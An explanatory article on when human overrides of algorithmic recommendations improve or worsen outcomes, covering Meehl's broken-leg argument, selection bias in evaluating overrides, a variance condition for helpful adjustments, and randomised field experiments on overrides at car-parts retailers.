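# When human overrides make algorithmic decisions worse

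## What is an override, and how can anyone tell whether it helped?

A person overrides an algorithm by changing or rejecting the decision it proposes. For example, a shop's software recommends a weekly order of 100 units of a product, and an employee changes it to 80. Retailers, manufacturers, courts, recruiters and hospitals all use systems in which a computer proposes a decision and a person makes the final one.

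According to Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, most firms let managers override their software because the managers might have private information. Private information is knowledge relevant to the decision that the manager has and the algorithm lacks. For example, a manager might know that roadworks will close the street outside the shop next week, which nobody has entered into the system. Another reason is the fear of leaving software unsupervised. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe pricing algorithms that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook was priced at $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

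Not every override is based on knowledge, though. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) notes that people may also depart from recommendations because their goals differ from the algorithm's, or because they prefer human judgement to a machine's (algorithm aversion). The shop's records show the same cut from 100 to 80 whatever the reason.

The employee has unrestricted discretion if she may change any order by any amount, without giving reasons or passing a check. Under structured discretion, a rule limits her. A 10% cap, for example, would have stopped her from ordering fewer than 90. Other rules ration the number of overrides, screen them before they take effect, or fix how her knowledge enters the calculation. Forecasters have long been familiar with this idea. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 of them, lists limiting judgmental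 adjustments among the basic principles that many organisations neglect. Under full automation, the shop orders 100 regardless of what she thinks. Overrides are usually compared with full automation, so asking whether the override helped normally means asking whether ordering 80 left the shop better off than ordering 100 would have.

### Where a person can step in

The employee in the example changed the algorithm's output, but she could have changed its input instead. Suppose the software forecasts demand of 90 and adds 10 units as a safety margin. She could lower the forecast to 70 and let the software calculate the order, which might be 78 or 83 because it would still account for delivery times and the cost of running out. Her knowledge about the street would then directly change only the demand forecast. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments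 to Forecast Inputs*, tested input changes of this kind at a chain selling spare parts, whereas Kesavan and Kushwaha's earlier experiment tested changes to a tool's decisions.

A person can also decide which cases the algorithm handles. The shop might have its staff handle new products and leave everything with two years of sales history to the software. In practice, companies mix these arrangements. At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms price the vast majority of products while managers watch the prices and can step in, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe.

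### Meehl and the broken leg

The debate over human exceptions to a formula dates back to at least 1954. That year, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical rules. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates Meehl's question as whether a person or a statistical rule predicts better when both receive the same fixed collection of data and there is a small set of possible outcomes.

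In a 1928 study that Meehl drew on, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and past employment, giving each factor a 0 or a 1 and adding them up. When the score predicted that a man would not violate parole, it was right 86% of the time; two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score produced a prediction for every man. Later reviews found similar results. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 comparisons and found the formula ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two sides roughly level in 48%, and the clinician clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) counted 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured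 statistics and 10% the clinician.

Meehl himself made the classic argument for exceptions. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, and will be right to ignore the table.

Meehl accepted the example but still insisted on counting how often the observer is right when he says a case is different. Suppose the observer changes the forecast from 0.9 to 0 whenever he believes he has spotted a broken leg. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if Glotz goes, 0 if he stays at home), so lower is better. If the leg is broken, the table gets 0.81 and the observer gets 0. If it is an ordinary Friday, the table gets 0.09 on average and the observer gets 0.9, which is worse by 0.81. Because the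 gain and the loss are the same size, he has to be right more than half the time to beat the table, however obvious the genuine cases are.

Recht explains why the formula tends to win on these terms. If the score is an average over many cases, the best prediction for a group of cases with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurred in that group, and counting is a good way to estimate that. The broken leg splits a group: "Fridays" becomes "Fridays with a broken leg" and "Fridays without one", and the rates differ. So an override can improve on a well-built formula if the person sees a division that is missing from the data. Meehl asked how people and formulas compare when both have the same data, which excludes that possibility, so his results bear on how well people weigh shared facts and much less on what their private information is worth. Formulas also become less accurate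 when the world changes faster than anyone updates them.

Recht objects to judging decisions by their average results. He argues that once everyone agrees to do so, the comparison is nearly settled in the algorithm's favor, and that a doctor or trial judge may rightly care about benefits to one person that an average doesn't record. This objection is strong for court decisions but weak for a retailer's stock orders, because the retailer places thousands of similar orders and depends on their total result.

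Business researchers asked instead whether models and people do better together. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found that combining model and manager beat either alone in all five business forecasting situations they studied. The combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better single source. They also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the two equally. Averaging can help because the errors in the two forecasts may partly cancel. If the errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the average forecast's error is (1 + ρ)/2 times as large, so averaging halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated and leaves it unchanged when they are identical.

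This supports combining the employee's estimate with the software's, which is different from letting her override it. If her estimate is 80 and the software's is 100, equal weighting gives an order of 90. She contributes what she knows, but the rule sets the final order, which makes it an early form of structured discretion.

### Why the obvious comparison misleads

The shop can't tell whether its employee's overrides help just by comparing the products she changed with those she left alone, because she chose which ones to change, presumably for a reason.

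Say the shop has 200 products. On 150 of them nothing unusual is going on, she accepts the recommendation, and each earns £10 a week. The roadworks will hit the other 50. Under the recommendation each of these would earn £2; her overrides raise that to £5. The overrides are worth £3 apiece, yet the products she touched earn £5 less than the ones she did not. In symbols, let Y₁ be the profit with the override, Y₀ the profit under the recommendation, O the products she changed and U the products she left:

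$$E[Y_1 \mid O] - E[Y_0 \mid U] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid O] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid O] - E[Y_0 \mid U]\big)$$

With the shop's numbers, 5 − 10 = 3 + (2 − 10). The last bracket is the selection bias, which has nothing to do with the quality of her judgement. Selection bias can also make her judgement look better than it is. In the web appendix to the spare-parts study, Kesavan and colleagues show that merchants made changes to 82% of the high-margin items and 79% of the low-margin ones among established products, and that the average change was larger for the high-margin items (17% against 13%). A naive comparison would credit the merchants with profits that the products would have earned anyway.

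Forecasts are easier to judge than profits. If customers want 88 units, a forecast of 100 missed by 12 and a forecast of 80 missed by 8, whichever one the shop used. Analysts can score both afterward without an experiment, as long as they know true demand. Sales figures can understate demand, because a shop that stocks 80 units and sells all 80 may have turned customers away. The relative ease of judging forecasts probably partly explains why, as Kesavan and colleagues point out, researchers had studied extensively whether human adjustments improve forecasts but had almost no causal evidence on whether they improve profits.

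Profit depends on what the shop did, so if the employee removes a product from the order, no one, including her, can later work out from the till receipts what it would have earned. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision-maker sees results only when she acts. Even a fully rational person can then fail to learn how good the machine is and keep overruling it indefinitely.

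The remedy is to choose at random which overrides take effect. The employee enters her changes as usual. For each of the 50 products she has changed, the computer then uses either her number or the recommended amount, with equal probability, so about 25 products end up in each group. Because the random choice doesn't depend on roadworks or margins, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except whose number the shop used. The difference between them (£5 against £2) therefore estimates the true effect of £3.

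A company can instead split all its products in advance into a group where staff may intervene and a group that runs automatically. This measures the value of allowing overrides. In the example it would be 75p per product, because only a quarter of the products get an override and the average includes the rest. Kesavan and colleagues used two such groups, which they called "augmentation" and "automation", and checked that they matched on margin, markup, earlier stock levels, supplier size and the share of growing products. No difference was significant at the 5% level, although markup came close. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes how Zalando tested its managers' price changes by blocking them.

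Randomised trials still have some difficulties. One product can affect another. If an ignored override leaves the shop without brake pads, it may also lose the sale of brake discs, which may be in the other group. People's behaviour can also change during a trial. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) consider people who come to defer to a tool too readily, people who tire of its alerts, and people who gradually learn when to trust it. They show that two designs common in past trials give biased estimates under all three patterns. An employee who discovers that half her changes are cancelled at random might well put less thought into them, so the trial would understate what she could do.

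Comparing honoured with ignored overrides also doesn't show how she would order without the software. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a way to compare the person alone, the person with recommendations and the algorithm alone, by randomising the cases in which the person sees a recommendation. Nobody can work out how the pair will perform from how each performs alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that a mixture of human and algorithmic decisions can do better or worse than both, and that even rare departures can be ruinous when decisions build on each other. For example, a plan that lets stock run down on Thursday because a delivery comes on Friday fails if someone cancels the delivery. Skill also differs between people, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests assigning advisers to students at random to separate the effect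 of an adviser's discretion from that of the tool.

### Accuracy is not value

In the week when customers wanted 88 units, the employee's forecast of 80 was closer than the software's 100. But if the shop makes £6 on every unit it sells and loses £1 on every unit left over, her forecast was less profitable. With 100 in stock, the shop sells 88 and loses £12 on the rest, for a profit of £516. With 80 in stock, it sells out and makes £480, which is £36 less.

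The usual measures of accuracy, such as mean squared error (the average of the squared misses), don't capture this because they penalise ten units too many as much as ten too few. If each unit short costs £6 and each surplus unit costs £1, a person can make a forecast less accurate and still save money. When demand is 95, raising an order from 90 to 105 doubles the error from 5 to 10 units but cuts its cost from £30 to £10.

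Errors also often cost far more on some products than on others. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the spare-parts chain's 17,476 products by gross margin over the previous year. The top tenth accounted for 62% of the total and the bottom half for about 4%. An average that counts every product equally gives the bottom half five times the weight of the top tenth. Merchants could improve thousands of forecasts in the bottom half, raise the chain's average accuracy, and still lose money through mistakes on a few hundred parts at the top.

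## When does a worker's private information justify an override?

The argument for leaving exceptions to people predates the software. In a 1945 essay reproduced by Econlib, the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that almost everyone has some "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that others lack and that nobody has organised into general rules. He argued that this knowledge is useful only if the people who have it make the decisions that depend on it.

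Buyers of car parts fit this description well. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually takes it to a dealer, which gets parts from the original manufacturer, such as Bosch. An independent parts chain's software therefore has little sales history to learn from when a part is new. But the manufacturer's staff know what dealers have been buying, and the chain's buyers can ask them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* reports that Kesavan and Kushwaha learned from interviews that such conversations happen all the time.

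People can also notice a change before it shows up in the data. Suppose a rival opens across the street and weekly demand for a product drops from 100 to 80. Software that forecasts from the average of the last eight weeks will still predict 90 a month later. An employee who saw the rival's sign go up can order 80 straight away.

This is a good argument for getting her knowledge into the decision, but a weaker one for letting her change any number she likes, because she will also change some forecasts when she is mistaken or only guessing. (She may also have her own reasons to order too much or too little, but we assume here that she just wants the best forecast.) Whether her changes help on balance depends on how well they correspond to the software's mistakes.

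### When a change reduces the error

Call the algorithm's error *e*, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and call the employee's adjustment *h*. If the software forecasts 100 and customers want 90, then *e* is +10. If she takes off 6, *h* is −6 and the new error is 4. In the web appendix to their spare-parts study, Kesavan and colleagues work out what happens over many such forecasts:

$$\operatorname{var}(e+h)=\operatorname{var}(e)+\operatorname{var}(h)+2\operatorname{cov}(e,h)$$

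The variance of her adjustments, var(*h*), is never negative, so reviewing the forecasts always adds some noise. The covariance is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her adjustments reduce the variance of the error only if this effect outweighs the noise:

$$\operatorname{cov}(e,h)<-\tfrac12\operatorname{var}(h)\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \rho<-\tfrac12\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_e}$$

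Here ρ is the correlation between the algorithm's errors and her adjustments, and the σs are their standard deviations. The half is there because an adjustment in the right direction can still be too big. If a forecast is 10 too high, taking off 10 fixes it, taking off 20 leaves it 10 too low, and taking off 30 makes it worse.

Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and a worker's adjustments have one of 6. The correlation between the two must be below −0.3 for her adjustments to reduce the average squared error. For example, imagine that every forecast is either 10 too high or 10 too low, equally often, and that she always moves it by 6. Moving it in the right direction shrinks the error to 4 and cuts the squared error from 100 to 16, while moving it in the wrong direction increases the error to 16 and the squared error to 256. The squared error therefore falls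 by 84 or rises by 156, so she has to be right more than 65% of the time to reduce it on average. Meehl's observer had to be right about the broken leg only slightly more than half the time.

So she needs to know both that the street will close next week and roughly how that will affect sales. *The Value of Context* (2024) addresses the common objection that an algorithm can never include every circumstance that might matter. It shows that if there are many such circumstances and the person supplying them doesn't know how each one affects the outcome, the expected value of the extra information is small. This holds even if that person can pick out the most useful facts and everyone believes what they say.

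The worker's information may also be wrong. Rekik, Glock and Syntetos (2017), in *Enriching demand forecasts with managerial information to improve inventory replenishment decisions*, give the example of a phone whose strong sales suggest that customers will want the same maker's new tablet, though they may not if the phone disappointed them. In their simulations, which used generated data rather than a company's records, adjusting orders helped even when the manager didn't know how likely the signal was to be correct.

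### Correcting a steady bias

Variance leaves out errors that always go the same way. Mean squared error includes them, and the adjustments change it by

$$\underbrace{(\mu_e+\mu_h)^2-\mu_e^2}_{\text{change in squared bias}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{var}(h)+2\operatorname{cov}(e,h)}_{\text{change in variance}}$$

where μ stands for an average. If the software forecasts 8 units too many on average, an employee who takes 8 off every forecast removes the bias and cuts the mean squared error by 64. Her adjustment never varies, so it adds no noise.

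A manager who subtracts 8 from forecasts that usually run 8 too high needs no private information. The past errors are on file, and a spreadsheet could make the same correction. Kesavan and colleagues therefore warn against treating every improvement in accuracy as evidence that managers have private information. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. They found that people consistently lower forecasts that run too high and raise those that run too low. A company that finds its staff doing this should probably fix the software, because making these corrections by hand leaves staff less time to learn about things like roadworks.

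Even a reduction in variance doesn't prove that an employee has private information, because she may have spotted a seasonal pattern in sales data that the software also had but used badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this. Researchers find pairs of cases with nearly identical recorded data, then repeatedly swap the expert's predictions within randomly chosen pairs and measure the error each time. Swapping should make no systematic difference if the expert relies only on the recorded data, so if the real predictions beat almost all the shuffled versions, the expert must be using something else. For example, two products might have the same price and sales history, but the employee forecasts 100 for one and 80 for the other because only the second sells to people who drive past the roadworks. Swapping her forecasts would usually make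 them less accurate.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors appeared to use information missing from a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than their decisions. So a person can have private information and still make worse decisions overall than the algorithm. A hospital might automate the decision and lose what the doctors knew if it considered only accuracy, or let them overrule the score too freely if it considered only the test result.

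### What the spare-parts figures show

At the spare-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues measured both sides of the condition. The merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361.16, so the covariance with the algorithm's errors had to be below −1,180.58. It was −2,064.82, which is a comfortable pass. The net change in variance was

$$2{,}361.16-2\times 2{,}064.82=-1{,}768.48$$

The merchants moved forecasts up and down by large amounts, mostly in the right direction. Their adjustments averaged 0.32 units, with a standard deviation of about 49, so almost none of the improvement can have come from a uniform correction. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that the adjustments also raised profit by 4.92% on average.

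The same figures show whether the merchants moved the forecasts too far. Suppose the chain had carried out only a fraction *k* of each adjustment. The variance of the error would have been var(*e*) + *k*²var(*h*) + 2*k*cov(*e*,*h*), which is lowest when

$$k^*=-\frac{\operatorname{cov}(e,h)}{\operatorname{var}(h)}=\frac{2{,}064.82}{2{,}361.16}\approx 0.87$$

This calculation uses the published figures, but Kesavan and colleagues do not report the result themselves. It suggests that the merchants overreacted slightly: on average, a change of 100 units should have been 87. Shrinking every adjustment by 13% would have cut the variance by about 1,806 instead of 1,768, a reduction only 2% larger.

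Scaling down adjustments can matter a great deal for less skilled forecasters. Full adjustments reduce the variance only if *k*\* is above one half, but smaller ones can help whenever *k*\* is above zero. With the earlier standard deviations of 10 and 6 and a correlation of only −0.2, full adjustments raise the variance from 100 to 112, even though the employee knows something useful. Scaling them to a third of their size lowers it to 96.

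She should adjust fully in the weeks when she knows about a street closure and leave the others alone, though, rather than apply the same fraction to every case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* finds that people tend not to do this. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. As a result, they made too little use of that information when they had it and changed the algorithm's prediction too much when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

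At the spare-parts chain, too, the effect of overrides varied by product. Kesavan and colleagues compared the mean squared error of products that merchants could adjust with that of products that ran automatically, after dividing forecasts by the number of stores under review. For growth products, which are new to the market, the error was 2.35 when merchants could make adjustments and 5.98 when they couldn't. For established products, it was 2.25 and 2.26. Growth products made up only 521 of the 17,476 items. Among established products, the merchants seem to have reduced errors on high-margin items and increased them on low-margin ones. Neither change was significant at the 5% level, but the difference between them was. A company that looked only at the overall average would conclude that its merchants' judgement was good for all products.

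### Better algorithms raise the bar

Suppose the software improves and the standard deviation of its errors falls from 10 to 5, while the standard deviation of the employee's adjustments stays at 6. The correlation now has to be below −0.6 instead of −0.3. In the simple version, where she always moves the forecast by 6, she has to pick the right direction more than 80% of the time instead of 65%. If the errors shrink to 3, she gains nothing even by being right every time, because taking 6 off a forecast that is 3 too high leaves it 3 too low.

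She can avoid needing a stronger correlation by making smaller adjustments. If she halves them when the errors halve, the required correlation stays at −0.3. People seem to do some of this without being told, since McKinley and colleagues found that users made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. They also found that managers reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from a system labelled "AI" than to equally poor ones from a traditional model, so managers may make large corrections to a new system that starts badly.

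It matters even more which errors the new software has stopped making. Say the old software ignored the weather and had an error variance of 100, with 36 from weather and 64 from everything else. The employee watches the weather forecast and corrects for it perfectly, which brings the variance down to 64. The company then adds weather data to the software, which alone brings the variance down to 64. If she keeps making her old corrections, she counts the weather twice, and the variance goes back up to 100, cancelling the whole benefit of the upgrade.

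If the upgrade had instead removed 36 units of error variance from other sources, she would have been just as useful as before. The software's error variance would again be 64, but her weather corrections would bring it down to 28. So a more accurate algorithm makes people redundant only to the extent that it supplies what they used to add.

Software can use a lot of the information that might prompt an override. Steinker and Hoberg found that adding weather data to a sales forecasting model reduced its errors by 8.6% to 12.2% on average, and by up to 50.6% on summer weekends. The tool in Kesavan and Kushwaha's first car-parts experiment already used prevailing weather and local car registries, according to George Mason University. A buyer who stocked extra batteries because Minnesota winters are cold would have been adjusting for weather the tool had already taken into account.

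Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a mathematical account of this double counting. In their model, a person and an algorithm each combine pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the algorithm's evidence that the person already has. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap could never do worse than the algorithm alone. Their model person instead treats the two estimates as independent and takes agreement between them as confirmation, even when both come from the same evidence. Her expected squared error is then

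$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+2\lambda\,\frac{\tau}{T}\right)$$

where τ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the algorithm's information, and *T* is the sum of τ, the precision of her own information and the precision of what everyone knew at the start. The term with λ is the price of the overlap.

Because of that term, the company does better to use the algorithm's estimate unchanged once the algorithm's precision exceeds a threshold. If her precision and the starting precision are both 1, the threshold is about 5.7 when the overlap is 10% and about 1.5 when it is 45%. So when the overlap is small, she can improve on an algorithm that is far more precise than she is. The model assumes that she never learns about the overlap. If she did, the threshold would rise.

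Human and machine errors can overlap heavily. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and machine errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about time series and prediction markets, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. When errors are as closely correlated as on ForecastBench, a person who replaces the machine's forecast with her own will mostly repeat its mistake. Asking the model to reason against the obvious view lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, but most of the other prompts tested made little difference.

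### Which knowledge is worth acting on

A worker's knowledge doesn't justify an override if the algorithm has already accounted for it, as happened with grocery planners. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts at a large European retailer. Planners tended to overcompensate for things like weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the researchers' university. A planner who sees a promotion coming and knows that promotions raise sales may be tempted to raise the forecast, but someone has normally entered the promotion into the system weeks before.

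Only half of the planners' changes improved the forecast. When they knew about something the system could not see, such as a local event or a competitor's actions, the chance of an improvement rose to more than 70%. In the earlier example with errors of 10 units, a 50% chance would have been too low to justify an override, but 70% would have been enough. With errors of 5 units, even 70% would have been too low. An override can therefore be unjustified even when it is more likely than not to improve the forecast, though these thresholds are only a rough guide because real adjustments vary in size.

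McKinley and colleagues advise stepping in only for a special event that is missing from the system, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor running short of stock. Algorithms handle these events badly partly because they are rare, so the data may contain no earlier strike to learn from. The planner may never have seen one either, but she can often work out the direction of the effect, and sometimes its size, even without sales history to support her reasoning. If the only other shop in town that sells brake pads has none until Thursday, its customers will probably come to hers. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking how much the forecast should change because of what the planner knows. Answering only that question can make her reasoning easier to check.

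New products are a more regular source of private information, and the spare-parts results support the idea that merchants do well on them. This is plausibly because merchants talk with suppliers, but that explanation comes from interviews, and the experiments did not randomise who talked to whom. The advantage shrinks once a part has been selling for a couple of years, because the software then has a sales history to work from and a tip from a supplier such as Bosch adds much less.

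Managers don't seem to concentrate their overrides on new products nearly as much as this would suggest. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study by four accounting researchers of one product category at an automotive parts retailer. Managers overrode the model's stocking recommendation about 48% of the time. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new product than for a five-year-old one, which at that rate is a difference of only two or three percentage points. Managers likely should not have made roughly four in five of their overrides, which accounted for 38% of all decisions. In another 10% of decisions, they left the recommendation alone when they could possibly have improved it.

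The evidence conflicts on whether people are useful when demand is volatile. The accounting researchers found that managers improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand because they anticipated changes in a part's chance of selling better than the model did. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people added most to machine forecasts over long horizons with low uncertainty, and least over short horizons with high uncertainty. Both findings could be right under the variance condition. Volatile demand makes the algorithm's errors large, which lowers the correlation a person needs, but she still has to anticipate the swings. A buyer may hear from a supplier that a part is about to sell in large numbers, but nobody at a supermarket can tell on Monday that unusually many people will want yoghurt on Tuesday.

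## What happened when car-parts retailers tested overrides at random?

Two field experiments at American car-parts chains randomised overrides and found opposite average effects on profit. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what stores stock, cut profitability by 5.77% when they overruled a tool for removing slow-selling products. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), the same two researchers and Dayton Steele found that merchants raised profit by 4.92% when they could change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. Merchants did well on new products in both trials, but the results conflict for older products, which made up most of the range.

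### The removal trial

Car parts are difficult to stock. Each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and the industry sells through its stock only about once a year, according to George Mason University. Yet a customer whose car won't start will go elsewhere rather than wait for a delivery. The retailer therefore built a tool that forecast demand for each item in each store and flagged underperforming products for removal. Merchants rejected more than half of its choices and kept those products on the shelves.

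To test whether the merchants were right, the researchers randomised stores separately for each product, following the merchants' decision in about 85% of the stores and the tool's recommendation in the rest. Suppose the tool flags an oil filter for removal in 100 stores and the merchant wants to keep it in all of them. The filter stays in about 85 stores and is removed from the other 15. Because each product has its own draw, a store that keeps the filter may lose the wiper blades. The 5.77% therefore compares the same products under the two rules, not the total profits of two groups of stores.

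The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, but the main estimate uses only 4,397 of them. The tool had flagged each of the others in fewer than 30 stores, and the retailer left the decisions on those to the merchants in every store. The 4,397 products gave about 542,000 product-store combinations.

Profit meant the margin on units sold minus the cost of holding stock, which the company put at 25% of the purchase price per year. If the chain buys a part for £40 and sells it for £70, each sale earns £30 and keeping one in stock costs £10 a year. A store therefore has to sell at least one every three years to cover the holding cost.

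The merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for growth products but lowered it for mature and declining products. The average effect was negative because the vast majority of car parts were mature or declining.

The evidence that merchants' overrides did better on growth products is stronger than the evidence that they did worse on average. The researchers repeated the analysis in seven versions, which included setting holding costs at 20% and 30%, excluding products that customers tend to buy together, and changing the minimum number of stores. The tool stayed ahead on average in all seven, but in five of them its lead was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The merchants' lead on growth products was significant at the 1% level in every version. The size of that lead is less certain, because dropping the most extreme 2% of profits cut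 it by roughly half or more. A small number of very profitable cases probably supplied much of it.

One of the seven versions counted a removed product as earning nothing. In that version, the mature and declining parts that merchants kept lost money on average because their sales didn't cover the cost of holding them.

Customers who switch stores could bias the result, though probably in the merchants' favour. If the tool removes an oil filter from one branch, a customer may drive to another branch where the merchants kept it. The sale is then credited to the merchants' decision, although the chain might have made that sale anyway.

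### The forecast trial

In the later experiment, the researchers randomised products instead of stores, and merchants could change the forecasts for one of the two groups. *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, lists 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, along with 24 merchants and 454,252 observations. The group averages imply that roughly one product in seven was managed automatically.

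On average, a product was added to 5.22 stores and removed from 20.78. These figures add up to 26, the number of observations per product, so each observation appears to be one product in one store where the stocking decision changed. Four in five changes were removals, so despite its different set-up, this trial also dealt largely with which stores should stop carrying which parts.

The 4.92% gain coincided with more accurate forecasts, according to the variance calculation for this chain. The researchers also checked the profit result in seven ways. Two checks used lower and higher holding costs. The other five each left something out: the most extreme 2% of profits, products that affected few stores, products with no sales, profits from leftover stock, or products that customers tend to buy together. Automation earned less in every check. The estimates from the five checks that left something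 out were between 0.07 and 0.16, while the two with altered holding costs were close to 0.5. Those two also had much larger standard errors than most of the others, possibly because they measure profit on a different scale.

The check that excluded products with no sales removed nine in ten observations, because car parts sell so rarely. The merchants' advantage remained among the products that did sell, so it didn't come only from saving holding costs on parts that nobody wanted.

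### Where the 4.92% came from

Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by gross margin, meaning units sold times the margin on each unit. The high-margin half of the range earned no more per unit than the low-margin half but sold far more units. So a "high-margin" product in this study is one that earns a lot in total, and its markup may be ordinary.

The researchers compared the effect of the merchants' changes in each tenth of the ranking. The last column below shows that effect as a share of the net gain.

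| Products, ranked by gross margin | Share of earlier gross margin | Share of net gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | +66.2% |
| Second tenth | 21.0% | +31.1% |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | +9.5% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 6.2% | +2.3% |
| Seventh to ninth tenths | 2.5% | −9.7% |
| Bottom tenth | 0.2% | +0.6% |

The top tenth accounted for almost exactly two-thirds of the gain. It had also earned 61.7% of the gross margin, so the merchants' changes helped it roughly in proportion to its size. The concentration of the gain therefore doesn't mean that merchants were especially good with a few products.

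Merchants' changes lost money in the seventh to ninth tenths of products. These 5,244 products had earned only 2.5% of the gross margin, yet the losses on them equalled almost a tenth of the net gain. If the chain had blocked changes to them, the overall improvement might have been about 5.4% instead of 4.92%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it relies on picking which products to block after seeing the results. One of the three losses was significant only at the 10% level.

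Among established products, merchants overrode the algorithm about equally often for high-margin and low-margin items. These overrides raised the chain's profit by 0.118 standard deviations per high-margin item but produced no detectable gain on low-margin items.

Letting merchants intervene helped most with new, or "growth", products. In a regression that considered margin, life cycle and supplier size together, being a growth product added 0.463 to the benefit of intervention, compared with 0.048 for coming from a large supplier and 0.026 for being in the high-margin half. But growth products made up only 3% of the range, so established products probably supplied at least two-thirds of the gain. The small number of growth products also makes their effect hard to measure precisely. If one product in seven ran automatically, the comparison group contained only about 70 to 90 of them.

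Seventeen of the 96 suppliers counted as large, and they provided about half the products. Merchants added more profit on these suppliers' products, but only on the high-margin ones, where the gain was 0.282 standard deviations. Low-margin products from the same suppliers showed a small, statistically insignificant loss. Merchants had changed 73% of the high-margin forecasts and 72% of the low-margin ones, so how often they intervened was almost no guide to where intervening raised profit.

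A chain that tracked only forecast errors would have concluded that supplier size didn't matter. Merchants' changes reduced the mean squared error from 1.64 to 1.49 for large suppliers' products and from 3.12 to 3.04 for small suppliers'. The reductions were about equally small, and neither was statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference in profit is that large suppliers' parts had somewhat higher margins per unit, so each sale saved by a better forecast brought in more profit.

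For high-margin products, both accuracy and profit improved when merchants could intervene. The mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 1.81, a statistically significant reduction of 29%. For low-margin products it rose from 2.18 to 2.69, although that increase could be due to chance.

### Motivation, opportunity and ability

Kesavan and colleagues explain this pattern with a framework from research on why employees share knowledge, citing Siemsen, Roth and Balasubramanian (2008). In this setting, a merchant improves a forecast if she has a reason to work on it (motivation), the algorithm leaves room for improvement (opportunity), and she can get useful information (ability). The researchers used high gross margin as an observable sign of motivation, being a growth product as a sign of opportunity, and having a large supplier as a sign of ability.

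Supplier size makes sense as a measure of ability if large suppliers know more about the market and talk to merchants more often. A merchant who hears from a big brake manufacturer that dealers are ordering more pads than usual can use that for dozens of parts, while a supplier with three products has less to tell her.

In their version of the framework, Siemsen and colleagues argued that the scarcest of the three conditions limits the result, so more ability is useless to someone with no motivation. The results for large suppliers fit this well, since merchants made money on those suppliers' high-margin products and none on their low-margin ones. The results for established products fit less well. The algorithm had plenty of sales history for them, which should have left merchants little opportunity, but merchants still raised profits on the high-margin ones. Perhaps even established products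 leave an attentive merchant enough opportunity to improve on the algorithm.

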